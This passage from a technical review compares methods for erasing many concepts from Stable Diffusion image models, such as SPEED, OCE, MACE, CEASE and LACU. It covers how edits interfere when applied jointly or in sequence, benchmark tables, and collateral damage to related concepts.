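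‖(W + ΔP)E − WS‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

The protection limits the edit to the part of each erased embedding that lies outside the span of the retained ones. If the embedding of an erased name has a cosine of 0.9 with that of a retained name, at most 44% of its length is available. A name whose embedding lies entirely within that span can't be erased.

The null space also shrinks as the retain set grows, because its dimension is 768 minus the number of linearly independent retained embeddings. With 100 retained celebrities, at least 668 dimensions remain. For artistic styles, Li and colleagues start with a list of 1,734 artists, which could easily use up all 768. They therefore also allow edits in a near-null space, which includes directions where the retained embeddings have only small components. The preservation error is then small but no longer zero.

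To keep that error down, they refine the retain set in three ways:

- **Filtering:** They calculate an edit that only erases, measure how far it would move each retained concept, and drop the concepts that move less than average.
- **Augmentation:** They add slightly altered copies of the remaining concepts, changed along the direction that affects W's output least, and filter these as well.
- **Fixed inputs:** They require exactly unchanged outputs for the marker that starts every prompt and for the empty prompt, since every image depends on both.

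They tested these additions by erasing Van Gogh and measuring how much images in the styles of four other painters changed. The average FID was 50.43 with the null-space restriction alone, 48.17 with the fixed inputs added, 38.02 with filtering as well and 29.35 with all three additions. Filtering, which shortens the retain set, gave the largest improvement. Including a concept that the edit would barely affect gives it little extra protection and uses up dimensions that the edit needs.

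### Orthogonal Concept Erasure: rotating the outputs

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, attribute interference to adding Δ to the weights, which changes the lengths of the matrix's columns and the angles between them as well as their directions. In a small experiment on pictures of a cat, halving the weights made little difference, rotating every column in the same way changed the cat, and rotating each column independently ruined the image. They conclude that direction carries the concept and that the angles between columns support image quality in general, but a test on one concept is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

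Their method, OCE, therefore replaces W with PW, where P is now a rotation (or, more precisely, any orthogonal matrix). The simplest version minimises

‖PWE − WS‖² + ‖PWR − WR‖²

This is the standard orthogonal Procrustes problem. Its solution is P = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the desired outputs multiplied by the transpose of the current ones.

A rotation limits the damage an edit can do, but it makes some edits impossible. It preserves every angle between outputs, so it can't map the outputs for two different celebrities to the same "person" output. If a retained output stays fixed, an erased output 30 degrees away can move at most 60 degrees.

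Sun and colleagues recognise that matching every name to its replacement creates conflicts when the list is long. Their full method instead treats the erased names as one subspace and rotates it away from directions that the replacement concepts don't use. It still protects retained concepts one by one, along with an average over all the tokens in the COCO captions.

In the 100-celebrity test, the version that matches individual names left 7.59% of the erased celebrities recognisable, while 91.37% of the retained ones stayed recognisable. Rotation with individual matching was therefore already fairly effective. Adding the subspace objective, as the full method does, roughly halved the erasure failures to 3.44% and raised recognition of the retained celebrities to 94.42%. However, it gives less control over what appears instead, since an erased concept may end up somewhere between its old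 meaning and its replacement.

The methods also differ in which matrices they edit. MACE changes both keys and values, SPEED only values, and OCE only keys. When Lu and colleagues trained adapters for the values alone, accuracy on retained celebrities was 38.65%, compared with 80.54% for the keys alone. Li and colleagues found that editing only the keys hardly erased Van Gogh's style, but OCE erases 100 celebrities by editing only the keys. The best choice seems to depend on the method.

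### Fifty celebrities in one test

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Thousands of Concepts*, compared several methods on the same 50 celebrities. They measured preservation on 100 other celebrities and on 30,000 COCO captions:

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised | COCO FID | COCO CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 91.35% | 90.86% | 14.04 | 31.34 |
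| UCE | 0.09% | 1.43% | 97.09 | 20.13 |
| SPEED | 3.75% | 73.82% | 13.98 | 30.89 |
| MACE | 3.29% | 84.64% | 12.40 | 30.38 |
| CPE | 0.37% | 88.26% | 14.13 | 31.29 |
| ETC | 0.24% | 89.37% | 13.61 | 31.17 |

UCE's near-perfect erasure score is misleading because the edit made almost every celebrity unrecognisable and badly damaged ordinary images. SPEED and MACE erased about equally well with no measurable loss in FID, but their CLIP scores fell by 0.45 and 0.96, so ordinary images matched their prompts slightly less well.

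SPEED also did worse than MACE on celebrities who were not erased, but it had a better CLIP score on ordinary captions. So which method ranks higher can depend on whether the developer cares more about preserving other celebrities or everything else.

CPE and ETC add nonlinear modules instead of changing a matrix. A linear edit maps a mixture of two embeddings to the same mixture of their outputs, whereas a nonlinear module can change one embedding strongly and a close neighbour hardly at all. The limit of 768 constraints therefore doesn't apply to them. They score 4 to 5 percentage points higher than MACE on retained celebrities. However, ETC is Seo and colleagues' own method and CPE is earlier work from the same group, so the comparison isn't independent.

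### From 10 to 100 celebrities

Li and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both tested lists of 10, 50 and 100 celebrities. Each cell below gives the share of erased celebrities that the detector still recognised, followed by the share of retained ones:

| Method | Tested by | 10 erased | 50 erased | 100 erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Li and colleagues | 92.0% / 89.7% | 93.1% / 89.7% | 90.2% / 89.7% |
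| UCE | Li and colleagues | 0.2% / 71.2% | 0.0% / 31.9% | 0.0% / 20.9% |
| MACE | Li and colleagues | 1.6% / 87.7% | 3.4% / 84.3% | 4.8% / 80.2% |
| SPEED | Li and colleagues | 1.8% / 89.1% | 3.5% / 88.5% | 5.9% / 85.5% |
| Unedited | Sun and colleagues | 94.4% / 97.5% | 97.1% / 97.5% | 99.2% / 97.5% |
| UCE | Sun and colleagues | 2.5% / 90.9% | 38.9% / 88.3% | 58.7% / 76.8% |
| MACE | Sun and colleagues | 1.9% / 96.7% | 3.8% / 93.2% | 8.0% / 91.6% |
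| SPEED | Sun and colleagues | 3.2% / 96.5% | 4.0% / 95.1% | 5.2% / 92.7% |
| OCE | Sun and colleagues | 0.6% / 96.9% | 2.7% / 95.9% | 3.4% / 94.4% |

MACE, SPEED and OCE degrade gradually. Going from 10 to 100 targets multiplies the loss on retained celebrities by 5 to 7.5, depending on the method and the paper. If each extra erasure did as much damage as the earlier ones, the loss would grow tenfold, so these results show no sign that damage accelerates up to 100 names. The comparison is rough because the losses with 10 targets are mostly smaller than the sampling error. Neither paper erased each celebrity separately, so an interaction term can't be calculated.

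Some of this stability also comes from retuning the settings to favour preservation on longer lists. Lu and colleagues set the weight on domain-specific preservation to 0.8 for one celebrity, 8 for 10 and 20 for 100. Sun and colleagues lowered their erasure weight from 1,500 to 900 as the list grew from 10 to 100. A developer who kept the 10-name settings for 100 names would probably see a steeper decline.

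The differences between the best methods are small. Each score comes from 500 images, so its standard error is roughly 1 to 2 percentage points. With 100 targets erased, OCE scores 94.4% on retained celebrities and SPEED scores 92.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. SPEED's lead over MACE in Li and colleagues' test, 85.5% to 80.2%, is less likely to be chance.

The methods differ far more in speed than in accuracy. Li and colleagues report that erasing 100 celebrities takes 5 seconds with SPEED and 29 minutes with MACE, which has to train 100 adapters. Sun and colleagues report 4.3 seconds for OCE, and object that SPEED's figure leaves out the time spent preparing its retain set. These times would matter little for a single edit, but they could matter to an operator who repeats the calculation whenever the list changes.

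Li and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both tested retention on the same 100 celebrities that the edit was set to preserve. Accuracy of 85% or 94% on these names doesn't show how well the edited model would generate a celebrity who was on neither the erase list nor the preserve list. The COCO captions test unlisted content, but they mostly describe everyday scenes that have little in common with portraits of famous people.

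### Why papers report different results for the same method

Part of the disagreement comes from the detector. On unedited images of the retained celebrities, it recognised 89.7% in Li and colleagues' test, 90.9% in Seo and colleagues' and 97.5% in Sun and colleagues'. Dividing each score by the unedited score makes the papers easier to compare. For 50 erased celebrities, the results are as follows, with recognition of the erased celebrities in brackets:

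| Method | Li and colleagues | Seo and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 36% (0.0%) | 2% (0.1%) | 91% (38.9%) |
| MACE | 94% (3.4%) | 93% (3.3%) | 96% (3.8%) |
| SPEED | 99% (3.5%) | 81% (3.8%) | 97% (4.0%) |

The three papers' results for MACE agree closely. Their results also agree on how well SPEED erases concepts, but Seo and colleagues found much more damage to retained celebrities than the other two papers did. SPEED depends heavily on its retain set, the names it is meant to protect, so a different choice of names could explain the gap.

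UCE's results conflict most. In two papers it erases the targets but ruins images of the other celebrities, while in Sun and colleagues' test it preserves most of the others but fails to erase many targets. These are the two ways the least-squares compromise can fail, so the papers may have used different weights for erasure and preservation. If so, the way UCE fails at 50 concepts depends on settings that the developer can change. None of the three papers found a setting at which UCE both erased and preserved well on 50 names, but none reports a systematic search for one.

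FID also varies between papers because they compute it differently. For MACE with 50 targets, it is 45.3 in Li and colleagues' results, 17.7 in Sun and colleagues' and 12.4 in Seo and colleagues'. Li and colleagues compare 1,000 images with those from the unedited model, and FID tends to be higher for small samples. Sun and colleagues also compare with the unedited model, but they used 10,000 captions in their tests on artistic styles and probably did the same here. Seo and colleagues, like Lu and colleagues, presumably compare with real photographs, since their unedited model also scores 14.04. With photographs as the reference, an edit can change many images without raising the FID, as long as the new images resemble photographs as much as the old ones did.

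## Erasing concepts one after another

When an operator erases concepts one after another, each edit can disturb the results of earlier edits and the model's outputs for unrelated prompts outside that edit's retain set. Erasing the concepts jointly lets the operator balance all the targets in one calculation.

### How the errors add up

Wu and colleagues analyse this problem for least-squares edits like SPEED's, which change only the value matrices. For a single erased embedding e with replacement s, the plain solution from the previous section becomes

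Δ = W(s − e) eᵀ(eeᵀ + RRᵀ + λI)⁻¹

This is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which makes it a rank-one matrix. If uᵢ is the column for edit i and bᵢ contains the numbers in the row, the edit's effect on a prompt embedding x is

Δᵢx = (bᵢ·x) uᵢ

The activation, bᵢ·x, measures how strongly the prompt triggers the edit. The edit moves the result along the output direction, uᵢ. An activation of 1 moves an erased name all the way to its replacement. The activation should be 0 for every other prompt, but SPEED's projection ensures this only for the retain set.

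After N edits with activations a₁ to a_N, the output for an unrelated prompt has moved by a₁u₁ + … + a_Nu_N. The squared length of that change is

Σᵢ aᵢ²‖uᵢ‖² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢaⱼ(uᵢ·uⱼ)

The first sum has N terms, one for each edit. The second has N(N − 1) cross terms between edits, or 9,900 for 100 edits. For an unrelated prompt, Wu and colleagues count the total as interference. For an erased concept, they first subtract the squared length of its own edit's change.

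The cross terms can be positive or negative, as in these examples with output directions of length one:

| Activations | Dot product of each pair of output directions | Single-edit terms | Cross terms | Squared length of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 1, −1 | 0.8 | 2 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 3 | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 0.8 | 3 | −1.6 | 1.4 |

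In the third row, the second edit undoes most of the damage from the first. Growth in proportion to N² is therefore the worst case and requires most cross terms to be positive.

If all activations equal 1 and the output directions have a mean cosine of r, the length of the change is √(N + N(N − 1)r), the same formula as for a sum of steering vectors. After 100 edits, the length is 10 for r = 0, 33 for r = 0.1 and 71 for r = 0.5, so even a mean cosine of 0.1 more than triples it.

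### Why the errors reinforce each other

Wu and colleagues identify two causes. One is that every edit uses the same replacement concept, such as "person". They split the prompt embedding into a multiple of the replacement's embedding and a remainder q orthogonal to it, so that x = ms + q. The activation then has two parts:

bᵢ·x = m(bᵢ·s) + bᵢ·q

Any prompt that partly resembles "person" has a non-zero m, so the first part can add to the error in every edit. Celebrity names all partly resemble "person", so these contributions probably tend to have the same sign and accumulate.

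The other cause is overlap between the output directions. In the plain solution, uᵢ = W(s − eᵢ), so every output direction contains the same term, Ws. Even if the outputs for the names and for "person" were all orthogonal and equally long, this shared term would give any two output directions a cosine of 0.5. The two causes are connected because reusing one replacement also makes the output directions overlap.

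Damage from earlier edits can also carry into later ones, because each new name is redirected to the model's current output for "person", including any damage to it. Later edits can then disturb the redirected name again. After 100 sequential edits with SPEED, a prompt for Tom Cruise, one of the erased celebrities, produced noise instead of a generic portrait.

### The two constraints in CEASE

CEASE, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, adds a constraint to SPEED for each cause:

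- **Keep the replacement fixed.** SPEED already requires an exactly unchanged output for the empty prompt. CEASE adds the replacement's embedding to that requirement, which forces bᵢ·s = 0 and removes the first part of every activation.
- **Avoid earlier output directions.** If the accumulated edits already have a substantial effect on the new target, CEASE finds their main output directions and removes those from the new edit.

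The second constraint doesn't require storing every past edit, because the difference between the current and original weights contains the main directions of those edits. This difference can miss directions in which earlier edits cancelled each other out.

Both constraints limit erasure as well as damage. Suppose earlier edits used the direction (1, 0) and the new edit needs (0.6, 0.8). The projection leaves (0, 0.8), so the cross term disappears, but the target no longer moves all the way to its replacement. Similarly, fixing the output for the replacement "person" leaves less room to change names whose embeddings are close to it, and the operator can't later erase "person" itself without dropping the constraint.

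### One hundred celebrities in sequence

Wu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested how well the model retained 100 others. Their baselines include two methods designed for sequential requests. Lee, Mai and colleagues (*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2025) remove the parts of each training update that would affect concepts similar to the target. Li, Xiao and colleagues (*Sculpting Memory*, 2025) retrain a changing subset of the weights and use the previous model as a guide. Concept Ablation, an older method, retrains the model to treat the target concept like a replacement concept.

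| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised | COCO FID | COCO CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 88.0% | 70.6% | 0.0 | 26.52 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 241.4 | 13.15 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.7 | 24.26 |
| Gradient projection (Lee and colleagues) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 303.9 | 14.15 |
| Sculpting Memory | 1.0% | 0.3% | 47.5 | 25.26 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 107.2 | 22.14 |
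| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 46.2 | 26.24 |

CEASE preserves 93% of the original recognition rate for retained celebrities, compared with 77% for SPEED, and performance on ordinary captions also degrades much less. However, it leaves a few more of the erased celebrities recognisable.

Sculpting Memory and Concept Ablation have COCO FIDs close to CEASE's, but both can no longer produce the retained celebrities. They mostly damaged concepts close to the targets, which COCO's everyday captions hardly test, so COCO scores alone would be misleading for these two methods.

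The collapse of gradient projection is surprising because Lee and colleagues designed it to improve Concept Ablation, yet here it damaged ordinary images far more than Concept Ablation did. However, the two baselines used different learning rates, and gradient projection ran for 2,000 steps per request while Concept Ablation ran for 100, so the result doesn't show that the projection itself caused the harm.

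Wu and colleagues also tested each of CEASE's constraints separately:

| Version | Erased recognised | Retained recognised | COCO FID | COCO CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither constraint (SPEED) | 0.3% | 54.4% | 107.2 | 22.14 |
| Avoid earlier directions only | 1.5% | 63.7% | 59.7 | 25.54 |
| Fixed replacement only | 3.5% | 65.2% | 48.6 | 26.23 |
| Both (CEASE) | 3.5% | 65.9% | 46.2 | 26.24 |

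Fixing the replacement achieves 96% of the full reduction in FID by itself, and adding the constraint to avoid earlier directions contributes only 2.4 more points. That second constraint alone achieves 78% of the reduction. The overlap makes sense because each cross term is a product of two activations and a dot product, so making either the activations or the dot product small removes much of the same damage.

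### Styles, instances and other models

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 artistic styles, replacing each with "art", and with 100 instances (objects or characters), replacing each with "object". They didn't measure recognition for styles, so the CLIP score has to serve as a proxy.

| Measure | Unedited | SPEED | Sculpting Memory | CEASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score, erased styles | 28.31 | 14.94 | 21.43 | 23.43 |
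| CLIP score, retained styles | 28.20 | 15.75 | 21.43 | 25.66 |
| COCO FID after style erasure | 0.0 | 188.8 | 42.5 | 50.3 |
| Erased instances recognised | 80.2% | 5.7% | 2.7% | 11.8% |
| Retained instances recognised | 78.6% | 66.2% | 2.3% | 71.0% |
| COCO FID after instance erasure | 0.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 | 62.1 |

SPEED did worst on styles, where it damaged retained styles almost as much as erased ones. CEASE was more selective, but the CLIP score for retained styles still fell about half as much as for erased ones. Wu and colleagues describe CEASE's COCO FID on this task as 73% lower than that of the strongest prior method. They calculated that figure against SPEED, but Sculpting Memory had a lower FID than CEASE.

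CEASE's results were similar on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but much worse on version 2.1, which has a different text encoder. There, CEASE left 34.2% of the erased celebrities recognisable, compared with 12.2% for SPEED, and preserved slightly fewer of the retained ones (69.6% compared with 72.0%). Among the erased instances, 47.7% remained recognisable. CEASE still had better COCO scores, but an operator who needs the targets removed would probably prefer SPEED on that model.

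### Does the order matter?

The result of sequential edits can depend on their order because each edit starts from the weights left by the previous one. To test this, Wu and colleagues ran CEASE on the same 100 celebrities in five random orders. The COCO FID averaged 46.3 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the CLIP score averaged 26.22 with a standard deviation of 0.05. This variation across orders is much smaller than the differences between methods.

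The test covers only CEASE, which should depend less on order than methods whose edits interfere more. Its results are also averages over all the targets and don't include recognition rates, so they can't show whether a celebrity erased early is more likely to reappear than one erased late.

Another reason for caution is that the images of retained celebrities differed more from the originals than in the main experiment. FID was 48.9 instead of 12.3, and LPIPS, which measures the difference between pairs of images, was 0.43 instead of 0.27. A smaller sample of images could raise the FID, but LPIPS rose too, so some other part of the set-up may have changed.

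### Interference in the weights and damage to pictures

Wu and colleagues measured their interference total after each of the 100 celebrity edits. With SPEED, the total grew steadily for COCO captions, "person" and "Tom Cruise", and rose sharply for "Tom Cruise" near the end. With CEASE, it was lower for all three and stayed near zero for "person", as the method's first constraint guarantees.

But the measure doesn't rank methods by image quality, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. UCE ended with slightly less interference than CEASE on COCO captions and on Tom Cruise, although its COCO FID was 241.4 and CEASE's was 46.2. (The published graph doubles UCE's values, which puts UCE's curve above CEASE's.) On "person", UCE's interference was about a thousand times higher than CEASE's.

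This may be partly because the measure covers only the value matrices, while UCE also edits the keys. The measure also treats every direction of change as equally harmful. The decomposition explains how errors accumulate in the value matrices, and the ablation shows that suppressing those errors improves the images, but comparing methods still requires looking at the images themselves.

### Drift in retrained models

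Lee and colleagues found a similar problem in methods that retrain the model. They erased 12 styles or 12 objects in sequence from a version of Stable Diffusion trained to produce 60 styles and 20 objects reliably. Concept Ablation kept erasing the requested concepts, but the model lost unrelated ones within a few requests and produced no meaningful images after 12. Sculpting Memory lasted longer but also collapsed by the end of the sequence. When the concepts were celebrities, Concept Ablation collapsed after six erasures.

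They attribute this to **parameter drift**, the distance d between the current weights and the original ones. If L is the model's error on retained concepts, a second-order approximation gives

change in L ≤ ‖gradient of L‖ d + ½‖curvature of L‖ d²

This is an upper limit, so drift makes damage possible but not certain. In their experiments, drift grew rapidly during sequential erasure and stayed almost constant when they erased all the targets jointly. The number of training steps didn't explain the difference, since the sequential model drifted much further even when both methods took 2,100 steps to erase six concepts.

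Lee and colleagues don't identify the cause, but another of their findings suggests one. When different targets had the same replacement, the weight changes were highly correlated. A joint edit may make the shared part of those changes once, while sequential edits add it repeatedly. This would also fit Wu and colleagues' explanation, although one paper studies training and the other a direct calculation.

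Several additions to training reduced drift and improved retention, including penalties on large weight changes and **selective fine-tuning**, which updates only the weights that matter most for the current target. They helped most with concepts of a different kind from the erased one, such as objects after style erasure. Other styles remained vulnerable, and the more similar a style's text embedding was to the erased style's, the worse the model retained it.

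Gradient projection addresses this more directly. A language model lists concepts similar to the target, and the method removes the part of each key and value matrix update that lies in the span of those concepts' embeddings. This preserved similar concepts best for both styles and objects, and combining it with the other additions helped further. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with selective fine-tuning and gradient projection together. Wu and colleagues tested the projection without selective fine-tuning.

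### A different replacement for each prompt

If much of the damage comes from sharing one replacement, using several might reduce it. *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (George, Murata et al., 2025) uses a separate replacement for every training prompt. To erase "apple", for example, the method redirects a sliced apple on a cutting board to a sliced red fruit, and an Apple logo on a laptop to another technology company's logo.

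Their method, LACU, repeats these steps for each request:

1. A language model writes 100 prompts containing the target and ten possible replacements for each.
2. The method picks the replacement that changes the image model's noise predictions least.
3. It trains the model to respond to the original prompt as the previous model responds to the replacement.
4. During training, it also rehearses the ten related concepts whose noise predictions are closest to the target's, along with some general prompts, and penalises changes to the weights.

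George and colleagues erased ten varied concepts, including Pikachu, Brad Pitt, bananas and Van Gogh's style, and averaged the results over five random orders. A vision-language model judged the images:

| Method | Targets erased after 10 requests | Related concepts retained, after 1 and 10 | General concepts retained, after 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 96% | 65%, 8% | 39%, 5% |
| MACE | 97% | 69%, 3% | 83%, 2% |
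| Concept Ablation | 90% | 73%, 34% | 84%, 34% |
| Gradient projection | 83% | 68%, 61% | 85%, 71% |
| Sculpting Memory | 73% | 70%, 58% | 84%, 67% |
| DUGE | 74% | 70%, 62% | 85%, 73% |
| LACU | 90% | 84%, 72% | 89%, 87% |

DUGE, from *Continual Unlearning for Foundational Text-to-Image Models without Generalization Erosion* (2025), replays a small set of stored examples to protect other concepts. It preserved them slightly better than gradient projection did, but erased less.

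MACE shows the difference between joint and sequential erasure most clearly. It can erase 100 celebrities in one edit with modest damage, but applying it ten separate times left almost nothing intact. Its merging step can't balance adapters from separate edits.

When George and colleagues used fixed replacements instead, retention of related concepts fell from 88% after one request to 41% after ten. With LACU's usual selection, it fell only from 84% to 74% over the same requests. This suggests that a fixed replacement is harmful, but the two versions also differed in how they chose concepts to rehearse. Without rehearsal, LACU retained only 39% of related concepts.

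Fixed replacements cause another problem when a replacement later becomes a target. If an operator erases apples by replacing them with oranges and then has to erase oranges, the old rule would replace oranges with oranges. LACU chooses replacements again at each request. George and colleagues report that training took slightly longer in such cases, but erasure was no weaker.

LACU takes about an hour per request on three H100 processors, while CEASE takes about 13 seconds on one. Neither paper tests the other's method, and erasing George and colleagues' ten mixed concepts is a very different task from mapping 100 celebrities to "a person". Gradient projection retained most concepts in the first test and none of the celebrities in the second.

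### Erased concepts that return

Sequential edits can also bring back targets erased earlier, since training on a new target may restore weights that an earlier erasure changed. An early benchmark, *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), therefore rechecks every previous target after each of six style erasures. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same six styles to compare its method, MiM-MU, with SalUn, which retrains the weights most relevant to the target.

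By the sixth request, the success rate for the first erased style had fallen from 84% to 64% with SalUn but risen from 98% to 100% with MiM-MU. MiM-MU trains the model to respond to an erased concept as the original model responds to no prompt, so every request uses the same undamaged reference instead of a replacement that drifts with each edit.

Even so, over the six requests, retention fell from 90.9% to 67.5% under MiM-MU and from 85.4% to 60.2% under SalUn. A model that is losing styles in general will also fail to produce the erased ones, so stable erasure scores may partly reflect this general loss.

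Li, Xiao and colleagues designed Sculpting Memory to stop erased concepts from returning as later ones are erased. It periodically changes which weights can train, replaces each erased concept with a broader category, and keeps the new model's predictions for that category close to the previous model's. After it erased ten types of object, a classifier still recognised them 8.4% of the time on average, compared with 17.5% when the set of trainable weights stayed fixed.

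That experiment avoided two of the main difficulties. Each object had its own replacement, such as "fish" for a tench and "power tool" for a chain saw. The dataset contained only those ten classes, so no others were left for testing retention. This may help explain why the method looked much weaker on the celebrities used by Wu and colleagues.

Concepts can also return without another erasure. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) used MACE to erase ten celebrities and then fine-tuned the model on other images. Training on only 50 images for 1,000 steps brought the celebrities back at a rate of 16%. An operator who updates a model between erasure requests would need to recheck the whole blocklist.

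### Avoiding repeated edits

An operator who still has the original model can restart from it at each request and erase the whole list jointly. Lee and colleagues found that this preserved other concepts much better, but the training steps add up with each request. By their step counts, handling six requests this way would take 5,600 steps in total, compared with 2,100 for sequential erasure.

Direct calculations take only seconds, so computing time hardly matters. In the joint tests described earlier, SPEED preserved about 95% of the original recognition rate for retained celebrities, while CEASE preserved 93% after 100 sequential edits. The tests used different detectors, so the small gap means little, but joint recalculation seems at least as good and doesn't depend on the order of edits. Wu and colleagues don't include joint recalculation as a baseline. CEASE is more useful to someone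 who has only the edited model or no longer has the full list of targets.

Model merging erases each concept separately from the original model, keeps the largest weight changes from each result and averages them. A new erasure request then needs only one new training run, and the order of requests doesn't matter. Among the general additions that Lee and colleagues tested, merging gave the best overall retention. It also beat gradient projection on the larger SDXL model.

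But averaging can weaken an erasure too much. When Lee and colleagues moved gradually from the original weights to the edited ones, many concepts stayed fully recognisable until a threshold and then vanished abruptly. A merged model has to stay past that threshold for every erased concept, and each model added to the average dilutes the other edits.

Other methods leave the weights alone and suppress features found by a sparse autoencoder. No weight changes accumulate, but erasing more concepts can still cause damage if the concepts share features. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports that retention collapsed under one such method, SAeUron, as the number of erased objects increased. The paper's own method separates the concepts' features more cleanly and largely avoided this collapse. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues,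 2025) assigns each concept to a single feature and reports 28.4% better accuracy than the previous best autoencoder method after removing nine objects.

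## Long and mixed blocklists in image models

A list of 100 celebrities is long but uniform. Every target is a person, so "a person" can replace any of them and one detector can score the results. Real blocklists mix people with styles and objects, and they contain closely related concepts, such as all the characters in one franchise. They can also run to thousands of entries, far more than the 768 independent constraints that one cross-attention matrix in Stable Diffusion 1.4 can meet exactly.

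### Damage to close relatives

Even a single erasure can damage concepts that resemble the target. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a benchmark of more than 100 concepts. The benchmark covers objects that look alike (cat and tiger), artists with similar styles (Van Gogh and Cézanne), members of the same category (goldfish and guppy) and things people often mention together (sun and moon).

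They erased one main concept at a time from Stable Diffusion and used CLIP to check whether images of related concepts still showed those concepts. Three of the methods they tested, ESD, AdvUnlearn and Receler, rely on training, and the last two also train against prompts designed to bring the erased concept back.

| Method | Erased objects recognised | Similar objects recognised | Similar artists recognised | Paired concepts recognised |
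|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

UCE looks the most precise, but part of its advantage comes from weak erasure, since it left the erased object recognisable in 42% of images. Collateral damage was greatest for artists, with Receler cutting recognition of artists similar to the erased ones by two-thirds.

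Images of the remaining concepts also looked worse. After UCE, MACE or AdvUnlearn erased "cat", images of related concepts scored between 72 and 75 out of 100 on an automatic rating of freedom from visual flaws, down from 88. Eleven people who compared pairs of images also tended to prefer those from the unedited model.

An obvious remedy is to add related concepts to the retain set. In Amara and colleagues' examples, adding animals such as tigers and panthers improved images of similar animals after "cat" was erased, while adding houses and boats didn't help. But the cat gradually reappeared as the retain set grew. The least-squares trade-off predicts this for overlapping embeddings, although the evidence is only a handful of pictures.

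They also tried erasing several concepts together. The rating for freedom from flaws was 71.9 when they erased the main concept alone, 71.4 when they also erased unrelated concepts, and 78.3 when they also erased paraphrases of the main one, such as "kitten" for "cat". Extra erasures can therefore reduce the damage, but paraphrases are barely separate concepts, so this result may not extend to a list of related but distinct concepts.

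### Leakage and damage on the same list

Liu and colleagues tested distinct but related concepts while developing DyME. They describe two sources of conflict. Updates for different concepts change the same weights in different directions, and related concepts share features, so it is hard to erase one fully without degrading the others.

Their list grew from 5 to 20 entries, all taken from CIFAR-100, a standard set of 100 everyday image categories. The first five were beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale. At each list length, they tested erasure on those five and preservation on the last 50 categories. The figures below for the five animals are averages of the published results for each animal.

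| Method | Five animals recognised, 5 erased | Five animals recognised, 20 erased | Other categories preserved, 5 erased | Other categories preserved, 20 erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 13.6% | 0.8% | 67.1% | 5.2% |
| SalUn | 12.6% | 3.2% | 74.1% | 11.5% |
| MACE | 8.0% | 3.1% | 78.3% | 14.7% |
| SPM | 14.7% | 47.6% | 87.3% | 90.1% |

The unedited model scored 96.8% on the five animals and 90.5% on the other categories. With 20 concepts erased, ESD, SalUn and MACE removed most of what they should have kept. SPM preserved the other categories, but the five animals reappeared in almost half the images.

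MACE's collapse is surprising, given that it can erase 100 celebrities with modest damage. It may have collapsed because Liu and colleagues ran each rival method with its default settings, whereas MACE's developers increased the weight on preservation as their lists grew.

### Celebrities and objects on one list

In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a mixed list of 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four terms for sexual content. They also tried shorter lists to see how interference grows with list length, comparing MACE with their own method, SuPLoRA. They measured retention on 100 other celebrities and 100 other objects, with eight images of each.

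In each pair of percentages in this table, the first is for celebrities and the second is for objects. The last column is the CLIP score for parent categories such as "person" and "bird".

| Erased | Method | Erased recognised | Retained recognised | COCO FID | COCO CLIP score | Parent CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 objects | MACE | – / 5.0% | 83.9% / 92.9% | 18.37 | 31.81 | 26.58 |
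| 10 objects | SuPLoRA | – / 0.0% | 84.6% / 93.4% | 17.95 | 31.92 | 26.97 |
| 10 celebrities, 10 objects | MACE | 6.7% / 8.8% | 81.6% / 81.3% | 18.51 | 31.45 | 26.01 |
| 10 celebrities, 10 objects | SuPLoRA | 5.0% / 0.0% | 81.6% / 87.0% | 18.04 | 31.71 | 26.85 |
| 20 objects | MACE | – / 7.2% | 81.0% / 79.9% | 18.75 | 31.21 | 25.93 |
| 20 objects | SuPLoRA | – / 3.1% | 83.3% / 82.5% | 18.09 | 31.44 | 27.35 |
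| 20 celebrities, 20 objects | MACE | 5.5% / 5.3% | 76.6% / 59.1% | 18.05 | 30.54 | 25.91 |
| 20 celebrities, 20 objects | SuPLoRA | 5.0% / 1.9% | 82.0% / 73.9% | 17.61 | 31.10 | 26.33 |

Erasing celebrities impairs retained objects. When MACE erased ten celebrities on top of ten objects, recognition of retained objects fell by 11.6 percentage points, almost as much as the 13.0 points lost when it erased ten more objects instead. With SuPLoRA, the losses were 6.4 points for the added celebrities and 10.9 for the added objects.

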